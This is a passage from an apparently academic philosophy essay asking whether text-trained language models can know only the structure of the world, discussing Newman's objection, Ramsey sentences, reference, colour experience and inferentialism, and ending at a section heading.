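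Coelho Mollo and Millière raised a further possibility in a 2026 post about their paper. A model's states might have content that does not match human concepts. P might track some combination of the city, its football club and the fashion trade that helps with prediction but has no name in any language.

### Words that occur without their referents

Williams mentions a difficulty for the idea that activations carry information about things by way of words. Smoke is a sign of fire because it usually occurs near fire, but people write "coconut" when there is no coconut nearby, and they write about things that are long gone, imaginary or still to come. If the word is a poor sign of the thing, an activation that responds to the word seems to be no better.

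Goldstein and Levinstein offer two replies to causal objections of this kind. First, causal chains can be long, as when cats cause people to write about cats and the writing shapes the model. Second, a representation and its object need not be cause and effect. A barometer reading represents a coming storm, although neither causes the other and a drop in air pressure causes both.

A more direct reply is that the objection looks for the information in the wrong place. The fact that somebody in Tokyo has just written "Paris" tells us nothing about whether Paris is nearby. But if the Seine ran through Lyon instead, people in Tokyo would write different things about Paris. What people say about a thing can depend on the thing even if the moment at which they say it does not. (This reply is an inference.)

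This view does not cover every name. Writers have produced an enormous amount of text about Sherlock Holmes, who never existed. Chemists passed the word "phlogiston" from one to another for decades, but the chain did not begin with a real substance. Even if a text-trained system refers to Paris, some other word it uses may not refer to anything. The same is true of people.

### Referring without knowing what a thing is like

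People referred to water for thousands of years before anyone knew that it was H₂O. Luke refers to Peano even though he could not tell him from Gödel. A text-trained system could likewise refer to Paris without knowing the city's nature or having perceived it. The view therefore conflicts with only one of the three meanings of "without relata", the claim that nothing settles which things the system's relations hold between. On this view, the people who described those things settled this by supplying the names.

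Even this conflict is limited, because a label that history supplies may be of no use to the system. The system might refer to Paris yet be unable to recognise the city in a row of photographs. Coelho Mollo and Millière say explicitly that they are not claiming models know what they mean.

The view can therefore support the comparison with epistemic structural realism, which also depends on reference. Physicists can be ignorant of what electrons are like only if they are talking about electrons. Similarly, if the words people use to describe things still refer to those things when a model uses them, the model can be ignorant of what those things are like.

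Russell's version, on which "south of" would be blank to the system, fits less well. If history can give "Marseille" a reference, it can presumably do the same for "south of". A model that produces "Marseille is south of Paris" would then have stated that very relation between those two cities, and not merely that some transitive relation holds between some two things. (These consequences for structural realism are inferences.)

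## Newman's objection that knowledge of structure alone is trivial

In Russell's version of structural realism, a text-trained system that has learned about Marseille and Paris knows only that some transitive relation holds between two things. Newman argued in 1928 that such knowledge is almost empty, because some relation with the required form always exists. Russell conceded the point in a letter that April. Philosophers largely forgot the objection until Demopoulos and Friedman revived it in 1985.

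### Sixty-four relations among four people

Any four people form six pairs. A symmetric relation between different people either holds or does not hold for each pair, so there are 2⁶ = 64 such relations. Three of them form a closed ring that includes everybody:

A–B–C–D–A

A–B–D–C–A

A–C–B–D–A

All three exist in any group of four, even if none of the four has ever met another. Russell's logic treats a relation as a set of pairs, and the set {AB, BC, CD, DA} exists as soon as A, B, C and D do. "Some relation makes these people into a ring of four" is therefore true of every group of four and false of every other group. Someone who knows nothing else about a group knows only how many people are in it. (Newman did not do this count, which illustrates his argument.)

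The same is true of every other pattern. If we ignore who is who, the 64 relations fall into 11 patterns, and every group of four has all 11. Newman's map of a ring of acquaintances ruled out some groups only because its lines stood for acquaintance. If the lines can stand for any relation, the map fits every group of four.

The general proof starts with any drawing of dots and lines, and the same number of things as there are dots. We pair each thing with a dot in any way we like, and define R as the relation that holds between two things whenever a line joins their dots. R has the structure of the drawing because we defined it that way. Newman wrote that any collection of things can have any structure, "provided there are the right number of them". Kleiner, in *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*, traces the problem to an imbalance in the structural claim, which requires the things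 to exist in the world but doesn't require anything in the world to correspond to the relation.

An obvious protest is that {AB, BC, CD, DA} is only a list. Newman called a relation fictitious if it consists only of the list of things it holds between, and he considered restricting the claim to real relations. But we can find a real relation with any structure by choosing names for the things it relates. For example, if we name four things a, α, β and γ, the relation "has a name from a different alphabet" links a to each of the other three, and links none of those three to one another. This relation is contrived, but it has a meaning beyond the list of pairs.

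The structural realist then has to say that the relation is important as well as real. Newman replied that we cannot judge the importance of relations if we know only which things they hold between, and that it would be absurd to count importance among the basic qualities of the world. Rudolf Carnap made a similar proposal in the same year. According to Demopoulos and Friedman, Carnap wanted to define every scientific term by structure alone, but saw that arbitrary lists of pairs would spoil the definitions. He therefore suggested treating "founded" relations, roughly the natural ones that we can experience, as a basic concept of logic. Demopoulos and Friedman side with Newman, and it is hard to see how logic could tell us which relations are natural.

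Newman concluded that we must directly know at least one relation between unperceived events, such as being close together in space and time. In his letter, Russell admitted that his published claim was "either false or trivial" and explained that he had always assumed a relation of this kind, which also holds among percepts. But Newman had already objected that if we can know one relation directly, it is unclear why we can't know other things about the unperceived world too. Demopoulos and Friedman add that Russell never explained how we come by such knowledge.

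### What remains of a Ramsey sentence

Demopoulos and Friedman applied the objection to the Ramsey sentence, in which variables replace a theory's theoretical terms. If a theory is consistent and everything it implies about observable things is true, then its Ramsey sentence is also true, as long as there are enough objects. We therefore learn nothing from the Ramsey sentence about the unobservable world except that there are enough objects.

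The toy theory of static electricity shows how this happens. According to its Ramsey sentence, there is some property X that every freshly rubbed glass rod has, and any two things with that property swing apart. This seems to commit us to a hidden property. But X could simply be the property of being a freshly rubbed glass rod. The first half of the sentence is then true automatically, and the second half states that any two freshly rubbed rods swing apart. In symbols, the Ramsey sentence is true exactly when

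∀x ∀y ((Gx & Gy & x ≠ y) → Sxy)

is true. There is no charge in this formula, and anyone can test it by rubbing rods.

The number of objects matters when a theory introduces hidden things. Suppose a theory holds that two invisible particles produce each spark, and that no particle produces more than one. The Ramsey sentence requires only some relation that links each spark to two invisible things of its own. If there have been ten sparks, any twenty invisible things will do, wherever they are and whatever they are like. (Both examples are inferences from Demopoulos and Friedman's result.)

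This outcome is worse for a realist than van Fraassen's constructive empiricism. Van Fraassen takes "electrons exist" to be about electrons, but declines to believe it. If the Ramsey sentence is all that the theory means, there is hardly anything left for him to decline to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Worrall and Zahar accept that a Ramsey sentence expresses only a theory's empirical content, but think this content, properly understood, is enough for a form of realism. They may be right, but then it is unclear what a constructive empiricist would need to reject in this realism.

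### Text in place of observation

For a text-trained system, text plays the part of observation. Suppose that a model has learned a theory of the world, with some terms for tokens and their positions and others for cities, stars and how they are related. If the model knows the world only by its structure, we should replace all the terms of the second kind with variables. By Demopoulos and Friedman's result, what remains is true if the theory's predictions about text are true and there are enough things in the world. The model's knowledge of structure then amounts to fitting the text, which is the textual adequacy that a sceptic already grants. (This is an inference, and no source makes the argument in this form.)

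Suppose a model has learned the order of 100 French cities from north to south. On the purely structural reading, it knows only that some relation puts some 100 things in a linear order. Any 100 grains of rice satisfy that description. To say anything about France, we have to add that the relation is "south of", and on Russell's version the model does not know this.

Newman's objection is compatible with a model being extremely good at texts that nobody has written yet, because textual adequacy extends beyond the training data. *Modelling Language* (2024) makes a related point against the complaint that language models only model their corpus. It argues that a perfect copy of the training data would be overfitting, which developers try to avoid.

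The objection also does not apply to the measurements of activation geometry. When Berdnikov and Liokumovich compared a model's activations with the night sky, they chose the relation beforehand: the positions of objects on the celestial sphere. The comparison could have failed, and for some prompts it largely did. Newman accepted that claims about structure are important when they concern "a given, definite, relation". An exploited correspondence, as Williams uses the idea, must likewise be with a particular pattern outside the model. *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2023) found that the word representations of larger and better models are structurally more similar to human brain responses. It concludes that Newman's objection does not apply to this result. This seems right, since researchers can measure the relations among both the word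 representations and the brain responses.

So researchers can make substantial claims about a model's structure, because they can name the relation that structure matches. It is harder to credit the model itself with knowing more than "some relation or other" without also crediting it with knowledge that goes beyond structure.

### Natural and causal relations

Philosophers of science have tried to repair the Ramsey sentence by restricting what its variables range over. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi argued in 2006 that one can restrict the variables to properties that are natural or causally significant. Under this restriction, the claim "Some natural relation makes these four people into a ring" can be false, because an arbitrary list of pairs is not a natural relation.

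In 2011, William Demopoulos raised two problems with this appeal to natural relations. Theories can make significant claims about relations that are not natural, and the original theory's significance does not depend on any commitment to natural relations. For example, the statement that electrons repel each other would still make a claim about repelling if repelling turned out not to be a natural relation. The Ramsey sentence therefore still differs from the theory in an important way.

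These are good reasons to deny that the repaired sentence means the same as the theory, but they do not show that the repaired sentence is trivial. A structural realist who never hoped to keep the theory's full meaning might settle for it. The heavier cost is the one that Newman identified. To know that a relation is natural or causal is to know more than its logical form, so Russell's version is no longer available. (This assessment is an inference.)

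Isaac (2019), in *The Allegory of Isomorphism*, argues that the triviality objection misuses the mathematics. There are as many fractions as whole numbers, so one can pair them off, but their order differs. There is always another fraction between any two fractions, while there is no whole number between 2 and 3. When mathematicians ask whether the two orders match, they mean the usual order of size, so inventing a new order for the fractions would not answer the question. Isaac holds that a claim that two things share a structure makes sense only if they already have relations to compare, and that there should also be some reason to expect a match, such as a mechanism that produces it.

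One can know about the mechanism before knowing the relations. In the 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel knew that nerves carry a pattern from a cat's retina to its visual cortex, but not which features of a scene the cells there responded to. Spots of light had no effect. Then someone pushed a slide too far into the projector, a line moved across the cat's field of view, and a cell fired. Hubel and Wiesel had correctly assumed that the cells corresponded to something in the scene before they found out what it was.

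A text-trained system also gets its structure through a causal process. Cities affect what people write, and the writing affects the model's weights. A defender of the structural view could therefore claim that the model has learned the structure of whatever relation led people to write as they did. This rules out the grains of rice. The claim is about how the model came to have its structure, so it does not require the model to know anything about causes.

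But it does not leave a single relation. The order of French cities from north to south is also their order from the longest midsummer day to the shortest, and from the lowest noon sun to the highest. All of these are real relations that affect what people write. If a model knew only the order and that something in the world was responsible for it, it could not tell which of them it had learned about. (The application of the causal reply to models is an inference.)

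### Keeping words that apply to observed and unobserved things

Pierre Cruse, and Melia and Saatsi in the same 2006 paper, also questioned whether a Ramsey sentence has to replace every word that applies to unobservable things. The encyclopedia explains that some words are mixed, meaning that they apply to both observable and unobservable things. People can learn the word "extended" from tables, for example, and keep using it when they talk about atoms.

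If we add to the theory of sparks that the invisible particles are smaller than a grain of sand, and keep "smaller than" in the Ramsey sentence, then not just any twenty invisible things can satisfy it any longer, because they must be smaller than a grain of sand.

Demopoulos replied that a Ramsey sentence that keeps the mixed words will still be true provided the original theory is satisfied, so its content is still only the theory's observational content and a claim about number. This is hard to accept if the mixed words keep their usual meanings. Whether there are twenty invisible things smaller than a grain of sand depends on their sizes, and neither watching the sparks nor counting the things would settle it. Still, keeping "smaller than" saves only what the theory tells us about size. "Produces" has become a variable, so all we know about how the particles relate to the sparks is that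 some relation pairs them up. (The example and this assessment are inferences.)

For a text-trained system, the mixed words would be those for order, number and repetition, because tokens come in an order, can be counted and can repeat. But these words help much less than "extended" helps a physicist. Number and sameness belong to logic, so a Ramsey sentence keeps them anyway. "Mars has two moons" becomes "something stands in some relation to exactly two things", and Newman already granted that we can know how many things there are.

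Order is more complicated because "before" can relate both kings and tokens. Louis XIV came before Louis XV, and in the text "Louis XIV" the token "Louis" may come before "XIV". If "before" means earlier in a text, it does not apply to kings. If it means what the two cases share, it is only the logical form of an order, which any 100 grains of rice can also have.

The reply does work where the things described are themselves made of symbols. In the alphabet, M comes before N in very nearly the way that one token comes before another, and the same is true of the lines of a poem or the digits of π. A text-trained system could know the relations here and not merely their form. Computer code may belong on this list too, but coconuts do not. (The transfer to tokens is an inference throughout.)

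### Relations that the describers have named

Newman's argument applies only when a variable replaces the relation. If Kripke's account of names extends to "south of", the people giving the description have already fixed what the phrase refers to, so the argument does not apply to "Marseille is south of Paris".

The history itself, not a description of it, fixes the reference. Suppose we gave the model the additional sentence "'south of' refers to the relation that people have in mind when they write it". On the purely structural reading, "refers to" and "have in mind" would also become variables, so the new sentence would be as easy to satisfy as the old ones.

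Demopoulos and Friedman point out that Hilary Putnam later developed a very similar argument, which he aimed at realism in general. If a theory is consistent and its observable consequences are true, someone can always assign things in the world to its theoretical terms so that the whole theory comes out true. Adding more text gives the person making the assignment more sentences to satisfy, but does not prevent the assignment. The causal chain from Marseille to the people who wrote about it is not a sentence, so reinterpreting the model's sentences does not change it. (This use of the causal chain is an inference.)

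Kleiner's work on consciousness gives a reason for caution. When a theory of consciousness claims that a person's experience has a certain structure, we can use our shared language to point out which structure we mean. Kleiner thinks we cannot do this with language models, because they do not use language in the same way as we do. By the same reasoning, a model's "south of" might not mean what ours does. However, Kleiner's problem concerns experiences that only the system itself could have, while anyone can compare a model's statements about Marseille with a map.

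This reply avoids Newman's objection by giving up the claim that the model's words convey only structure. A defender of the comparison with structural realism can accept this on the milder versions of that view, which hold that we can know what the relations are without knowing what their relata are like. But as with the photocopied atlas, words can have a reference without anything in the system knowing it, so the reply supports claims about what the model's sentences mean better than claims about what the model knows.

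### Votsis on structure found by observation

Ioannis Votsis defends Russell more directly in *Is Structure Not Enough* (2003). He argues that a discovery can be informative even if mathematics could have supplied the same result. We know from arithmetic that 133 and 123 make 256, but someone who counts two piles of 133 and 123 objects and reaches 256 has still learned something about the objects, as the consequences of a miscount would show. Set theory likewise guarantees that every possible structure belongs to some relation, but we need observation to find out which structures the relations between observable things have. Russell's principles then let us infer that the corresponding relations between unobservable things have the same structures.

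The example is an awkward choice, because the number of things is the one fact that Newman agreed we could discover. The inference from observable to unobservable relations is more important. The "corresponding" relation is presumably the one responsible for what we observe, so the defence works by restricting the claim to causal relations. With that restriction it carries over to models quite well. There are 360 ways to arrange the seven days of the week in a ring, and set theory guarantees a relation for each, but the models that Engels and colleagues studied had learned the one in the calendar. (These comments are inferences.)

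Votsis also argues, following Quine, that nobody can pick out a relation uniquely. We have to use other words to say which relation we mean, and somebody could ask what those words refer to, and so on without end. Observation and structure can reduce the number of unintended interpretations but never eliminate them. If Votsis is right, a model's failure to single out "south of" is not a special defect, because people fail too. But people have much more to narrow the choice with. Someone who walks south from Paris for long enough will notice that the noon sun gets higher, and that walking south and looking at the sun are different things.

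### Matching without labels

Once the relation is given, structure can determine a lot. Suppose we have ten points from a language model and ten from a model trained on images, and we know that both sets stand for the same ten kinds of thing. There are 10 × 9 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 ways to pair them, and only one is right. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tested whether the distances within each set are enough on their own to find the right pairing.

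They took ten categories of picture, such as cats, dogs and aeroplanes. For each category they averaged a vision model's activations over many pictures, and a language model's activations over several short texts. They then measured the distance between every two categories in each model. If X_ij is the distance between categories i and j in the vision model, and Y_kl the distance between categories k and l in the language model, the best pairing π is the one that makes this sum as small as possible:

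Σ_ij (X_ij − Y_π(i)π(j))²

With ten categories, a computer can try every pairing. Random guessing would get 10 per cent of the categories right on average, and most of the 32 vision models did better. DINOv2, which learned from images without labels or captions, did best. In the main test it got 80 per cent of the categories right on one set of pictures and 100 per cent on another. With a different language model, it also reached 100 per cent on the first set.

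Schnaus and colleagues also built a classifier without using any labelled pictures. A program sorted the pictures into ten clusters by similarity, and the matching method assigned a word to each cluster. The best version labelled 51.1 per cent of the pictures correctly.

The results for more than ten categories are weaker than they may look, because the researchers chose subsets from collections of 100 categories by how well their distances agreed under the correct pairing. Accuracy was high for small subsets and fell as they grew. These results show that some sets of categories match well, but not that a typical set does. Some of the agreement may also come from the pictures themselves, because untrained networks and even raw pixel values showed a weaker form of it. For example, pictures of farm animals tend to contain a lot of green.

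Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, used a similar method to compare people's judgements of colour with those of language models. In their data, 426 people with typical colour vision rated how different pairs of colours looked, on a scale from 0 to 7. The pairs, 4,278 in all, came from 93 colours. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the same pairs from hex codes, which specify how much red, green and blue a colour contains. A program then matched the two sets of 93 colours without labels showing which were the same.

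| Compared with people who have typical colour vision | Correlation of ratings | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB, a standard formula for colour difference | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB, distance between amounts of red, green and blue | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |
| Chance | – | 1.1% |

The match shows that GPT-4 and the LAB formula are not equally good, although their correlations are similar. The low score for RGB also suggests that GPT-4 was not simply calculating with the numbers in the hex codes. However, as Kawakita and colleagues note, GPT-4 may have learned about colour from images as well as text, so it is not a clear case of a text-trained system. They also compared the models' answers, not their activations.

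The two experiments show that we can use structure to work out which thing is which when we are given the relation. They don't refute Newman, because his objection concerns what we know when nobody has told us the relation, and the researchers decided in advance to compare distance or rated difference.

Even when we know what relation a structure represents, symmetry can prevent us from identifying the things related. We know that the lines in Newman's ring of four stand for acquaintance, but eight labellings fit it equally well. If the seven days of the week lay at equal distances round a circle, 14 of the 5,040 ways to name them would fit perfectly, because one could start at any of the seven points and go round in either direction. More computing would not help us choose between these. Schnaus and colleagues mention the same problem, and add that abstract concepts such as freedom of speech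 may have no counterpart in pictures.

A few labels remove most of the ambiguity. If someone tells us which point is Monday, only two of the 14 namings remain, and if they also point out Tuesday, only one does. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes a related experiment in which Aho and colleagues gave a program some known pairs of words and images, then asked it to match two new words with two new images by comparing them with the known ones. Guessing would be right half the time, but the program was right about 80 per cent of the time with 21 known pairs and about 90 per cent with 83. Only someone who can see the pictures could give such pairs to a text-trained system.

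## Whether structure can be separated from nature

We can claim to know the structure of things but not their nature only if we can tell the two apart. Stathis Psillos, a critic of epistemic structural realism, doubts that we can. In his view, saying what a thing is is the same as saying how it behaves and relates to other things. If he is right, a text-trained system that learns enough relations thereby learns what things are like.

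### Mass and "red"

Votsis (2004), in *The Epistemological Status of Scientific Theories*, describes Psillos's objection that nature and structure form a continuum. Psillos regards talk of a "nature" over and above a thing's physical and mathematical description as a relic of the medieval "forms" and "substances" that the scientific revolution discarded. His example is mass. As physicists learn more about the properties of mass, they learn more about its nature, and once they have listed all its properties and relations, there is nothing left to add.

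A list of facts about mass might begin with how a push of 10 newtons accelerates a 2-kilogram body at 5 metres per second squared and a 5-kilogram one at only 2. It might then add that bodies with more mass attract each other more strongly, and that a body at rest has an energy of mc². It is hard to say where this list stops describing what mass does and starts describing what mass is.

But by "structure" Russell meant only logical and mathematical form, and there we can draw a sharp line. Compare a weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k with an electrical circuit that contains a coil of inductance L and a capacitor of capacitance C. If x is the displacement of the weight, q is the charge on the capacitor, and two dashes stand for acceleration or its electrical equivalent, then without friction or resistance:

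m x″ + k x = 0

L q″ + q / C = 0

Mass has the same place in the first equation as inductance has in the second. Someone who knew only the form of the equation could not tell whether the quantity in that place was mass or inductance. Frigg and Votsis give a similar pair of systems, a lead ball on a spring and the voltage across a condenser.

Votsis can therefore reply that form is only some of what there is to know about a thing. To know the form of mass is to know part of its nature, and the rest may still be out of reach. This works for Russell's version of structural realism. It is less help to someone who holds a milder version and claims to know that mass resists being pushed, because most people would call that knowledge of what mass is. The philosopher David Papineau, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, says that restricting belief to structural claims "is in fact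 no restriction at all". That seems wrong about form but may well be right about behaviour. (The comparison with inductance and this verdict are inferences.)

We can make the same kind of list for "red" from text alone. Red is closer to orange than to green. Blood and ripe tomatoes are red, and nothing is both red and green all over. Red light has the longest visible wavelengths, roughly 620 to 750 nanometres. Red flowers darken at dusk sooner than blue ones. From the first item we learn little more than that red has a place in some order, as a musical note does, but the full list fits only red.

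Most people will protest that the list still leaves out what red looks like. A follower of Psillos could answer that the look of red is a fact about human vision, so that the list for red surfaces is complete without it. That is a fair answer about tomatoes, but it only moves the problem. The describers wrote about seeing as well as about tomatoes, and we can ask of their descriptions of seeing whether a reader who has never seen anything learns from them what seeing red is like. (Psillos did not discuss text-trained systems, and the application to "red" is an inference.)

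### The claim that nothing is left over

Ontic structural realists accept that there are no hidden natures. James Ladyman drew on Psillos's objection to reach this view, and he and Steven French also argued for it from quantum physics.

Suppose we drop two coins at random into two boxes. There are four equally likely arrangements, and in two of them each box holds one coin, so the chance of that result is one half. For two bosons, a kind of particle, and two possible states, physicists count only three arrangements: both in one state, both in the other, or one in each. Swapping the particles does not make a new arrangement. If the three are equally likely, the chance of one in each state is a third. We can conclude either that the particles are not individuals or that they are individuals whose identity no measurement can detect. Ladyman and French say that physics does not settle which is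 true, and that we should give up the idea that individuals are basic.

Votsis objects that if physics leaves the question open, so should we. Frigg and Votsis add that physics also leaves open what properties are, which is little reason to stop believing in them.

The more common complaint is that relations require relata. Frigg and Votsis quote Jacob Busch: "A relation might take anything as its relata, but it always takes something." Psillos, in *The Structure, the Whole Structure, and Nothing but the Structure?* (2006), likewise argues that structures need objects.

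One reply is that whatever looks like an object is itself a structure. An atom is a nucleus and electrons in certain relations, a nucleus is protons and neutrons, and a proton is quarks. This reply works only if the series never ends, and nobody knows whether it ends.

The encyclopedia describes a more modest reply from Michael Esfeld, that relata exist but have no properties of their own apart from their relations. An example from Simon Saunders makes this more plausible. Two electrons can be in a state in which their spins are opposite in every direction, although neither has a definite spin by itself. No property distinguishes them, but nothing can have a spin opposite to its own, so there must be two. Critics say that the relation presupposes two things and so cannot explain why there are two. Even if they are right, the example shows that we can know there are two relata without finding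 any hidden difference between them.

This position promises less for language models than it might seem to. Most ontic structural realists do not reduce relations to their logical form, since for them "larger than" still means larger than. Even if things have no hidden natures, a system that knew only the form of the relation between Marseille and Paris would still have to learn that the relation is "south of". (This consequence is an inference.)

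### The claim that something is left over and nobody can know it

Frank Jackson, Rae Langton and David Lewis draw the opposite conclusion. They think physicists learn what mass does but never what it is that does it. Langton calls her view "Kantian Humility", after Kant's claim that we cannot know things in themselves, and Lewis calls his "Ramseyan Humility". According to the encyclopedia, Jackson acknowledges that identifying a thing's nature with its relations can block the argument, but he thinks this leaves it mysterious what stands in the relations.

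Lewis's version can be illustrated with the Ramsey sentence for mass, "There is some property that makes bodies resist pushes and attract one another." Suppose two different properties, M and N, could each have done this. A world in which M does it and a world in which N does it would have the same orbits and the same scale readings, so no experiment could show us which one we live in.

An ontic structural realist will deny that M and N are two properties, because on this view a property is nothing beyond what it does. It is hard to see what could settle the disagreement, since both sides can accept every result in physics. The argument for humility will therefore mostly persuade people who already think that a role needs something to fill it.

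A similar argument works for red. Suppose everyone who ever wrote about colour had, from birth, seen green where we see red and red where we see green. They would still have learned to call tomatoes "red" and written the same books, and training on those books would have produced the same model. If the relations among colours are symmetrical enough to allow the swap, nothing in the text could indicate which experience the writers had.

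The comparison with physics strains at this point. Nobody is in a position to tell M from N. But anyone who can see red seems to know which experience they are having, even if they can't convey it to anyone else. The encyclopedia mentions Peter Unger, who held that our knowledge of the world is purely structural and that the qualities of experience are the part of reality that is not structural. If so, a text-trained system lacks precisely what people have in addition to structure. Its ignorance of mass is the same as ours, and its ignorance of red is not. (This contrast is an inference, and so is the extension of Russell's colour swap from one person to all the describers.)

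### What kind of lack it is

Jackson also wrote the best-known story about what colour descriptions leave out. In 1982 he imagined Mary, a scientist who has learned every physical fact about colour vision while living in a black-and-white room. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she seems to learn something. Some philosophers say that she learns a new fact. Others say that she only becomes acquainted with something she already knew all about, as when one meets a person whose biography one has read. Lewis said that she gains the ability to recognise, remember and imagine red. He thought that there is a fact about the nature of mass that nobody can know, but no extra fact about red for Mary to learn.

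Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, approaches the problem by asking what a mind without senses could think. He uses the term "pure thinker" for a being that thinks but has never been able to sense. Avicenna came close to describing one in the eleventh century when he imagined a man created in mid-air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart, who feels nothing and still knows that he exists. That man could see if someone uncovered his eyes, so Chalmers prefers the simpler case of a machine with no senses that thinks only about arithmetic. The machine judges that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes.

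If every concept were partly made of sensory experience, a pure thinker, meaning a machine that thinks without senses, would be impossible. Chalmers thinks the evidence from human psychology supports only the weaker claim that some concepts are partly sensory. The concept "red" is, or at least can be, but this is much less plausible for "two". He therefore accepts that a mind without senses would be limited in what it could think, but holds that it could still think. He does not claim that language models think. He also does not count them as pure thinkers, since they have inputs, and he notes that text could be treated as a kind of sense.

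Even if a text-trained system can have thoughts, on Chalmers's account it could not have the concept of red that depends on seeing. It might have another concept of red, like that of a person blind from birth, who can know that tomatoes are red and can use the word as sighted people do by deferring to them. But neither could have a thought that needs the sensory concept, such as the thought a sighted person has on looking at a tomato and judging that red looks like this. If such thoughts can be true, there are truths that the system cannot consider and therefore cannot know.

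The argument that language models lack an ability is weaker than it looks. A system that has only ever received text cannot recognise a red patch, but a camera can turn the patch into three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue light, and a program can write those numbers out as text. A model that has read enough about colour codes will then call 200, 30, 30 red. The camera gives the model input without teaching it anything new about red, much as a lamp does for someone in a dark room. It is harder to say whether a model could imagine red, because it is unclear what would count as doing so.

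A text-trained system therefore certainly lacks acquaintance with red. It can gain part of the ability quite cheaply, and it lacks knowledge only if there is a fact about how red looks that one must see red to grasp. The last point matters most for structural realism. Physicists who do not know the nature of mass are not short of a skill or an introduction. If Mary learns no new fact, then the system's position with respect to red is not the one that epistemic structural realists describe. (Chalmers does not draw these conclusions, which are inferences from his account and from the story of Mary.)

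### Meaning as a role in inference

Some philosophers of language hold a similar view that there is nothing beyond structure. Inferentialists think a word's meaning is its role in inference. For example, we can infer "the scarf is red" from "the scarf is scarlet", and then infer "the scarf is coloured" and "the scarf is not green". On this view, knowing what "red" means is having mastered inferences like these, and the word does not have to stand for anything further, such as an inner sample of the colour.

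Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that Robert Brandom's form of inferentialism suits language models. They prefer it to distributional semantics, which identifies a word's meaning with the pattern of contexts in which it occurs. The two accounts differ on "hot" and "cold", which occur in very similar contexts although "the soup is hot" rules out "the soup is cold". Arai and Tsugawa also like that Brandom explains meaning without first appealing to what goes on in a speaker's mind, so one can ask whether a model's words mean anything without deciding whether the model is conscious.

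Part of Arai and Tsugawa's case assumes what a sceptic denies. They reject the rival theory that a sentence's meaning is the conditions under which it would be true, because that theory would imply that models produce language without meaning, which they find counterintuitive. Bender and Koller, who wrote about the octopus on the cable, would not find it counterintuitive. Arai and Tsugawa also acknowledge significant tensions between inferentialism and the way networks process language.

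Brandom's theory is also an awkward basis for defending the models because he treats inference as a social practice. Someone who calls a scarf red is committed to its being coloured, and other people can hold them to that commitment or ask for reasons. *Asymmetric Communication* could therefore use the same theory against the models. Arai and Tsugawa answer that human feedback in training brings in the norms. But feedback provides norms only in a limited sense, since a trainer can correct a dog without the dog owing anyone a reason.

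Brandom also thinks that the meaning of "red" includes the circumstances in which people may apply the word, such as seeing something red, as well as inferences between sentences. He allows that such inferences might be enough for some mathematical words. If so, a text-trained system would have the whole meaning of "prime" but only part of the meaning of "red". Chalmers reaches a very similar division from psychology.

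Do language models provide evidence for inferentialism? They show that a system can learn a great deal about which sentences follow from which by reading, and this was not obvious beforehand. But someone who thinks that meaning also requires sight can accept that result. Even the learning is uneven. Detkov and Thomson's language models did not learn to get from parent to child, yet this inference is about as central to the meaning of "parent" as any. The models are better evidence about how much of a word's role one can pick up from text than about whether the role is all there is to meaning. (This assessment is an inference.)

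### Number, chess, kinship and colour

Whether anything is left over seems to depend on the subject. (The comparison that follows is an inference, apart from the views that it attributes to particular philosophers.)

Numbers are the best case for the view that nothing is left over once structure has been described. Mathematicians have built the numbers out of sets in several ways. In one, 0 is the empty set and each number is the set of all smaller numbers, so 0 is a member of 2. In another, each number after 0 is the set whose only member is the number before it, so 0 is not a member of 2. Every sum comes out the same in both, and no fact of arithmetic shows which construction is right. Russell nevertheless insisted that if numbers are anything at all, "they must be intrinsically something", and according to the encyclopedia, Paul Benacerraf also denied that there could be objects with only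 structural properties. Even if they are right, the people who wrote the arithmetic books have no knowledge of the hidden nature of 2 that a language model lacks.

In chess we can see what fills each role, but the game does not depend on it. A bishop is whatever starts on certain squares and moves diagonally. If the wooden one gets lost, a bottle cap can take its place, and the bottle cap is then the bishop. This fits Busch's remark about relations, since a bishop has to be something but could be almost anything. Jackson thinks that something must likewise fill the role of mass, even though nobody can observe it, whereas an ontic structural realist thinks that in physics there are only relations, which correspond to the moves in chess.

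A player who has read the rules and many games, but has never touched a board, knows what a bishop is. Structure also determines what a whole game is. If two players take turns choosing numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins, they are playing noughts and crosses. The nine numbers fit into a square in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other three of them do. The two versions look different, and one is harder to play in one's head, but these differences concern the players rather than the game itself.

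Kinship terms differ in how much of their meaning is structural. "Parent" and "brother" fully define "uncle", but structure alone does not define "parent". Frigg and Votsis use fatherhood to distinguish the meaning of a relation from a list of the pairs it holds between, such as Philip and Alexander. A family tree gives the list. The same tree could record how scribes copied manuscripts, with each father as an original and each child as a copy. Knowing that it is a tree of people requires knowing something about birth or bringing up children, which the diagram does not contain.

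A model can learn from text that a mother carries a child for about nine months, that parents usually feed and house their children, and that courts argue about custody. These facts rule out the manuscripts. Whether they are enough depends on whether more relations would explain "birth" and "feed", as they explain "uncle", or whether these words are like "red". Some such words probably are like "red". A person who has never been hungry, tired or held by anyone would miss something in a description of childhood, though it is hard to say that they would not know what a parent is.

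Colour is the case in which relations leave out the most. A reader with a complete set of relations would know which things are red, how red compares with every other colour and what people do when they see it. That reader would still lack something that sighted people have before they read anything.

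## Whether the structure learned belongs to the world or to the describers

A text-trained system learns relations from what people write, and people notice some things, ignore others and share mistakes. Much of the structure it has learned might therefore belong to the way people see and describe things rather than to the things themselves. Stathis Psillos raised a similar doubt about Russell's attempt to infer the structure of the world from the structure of experience.

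### Psillos's objection to Russell

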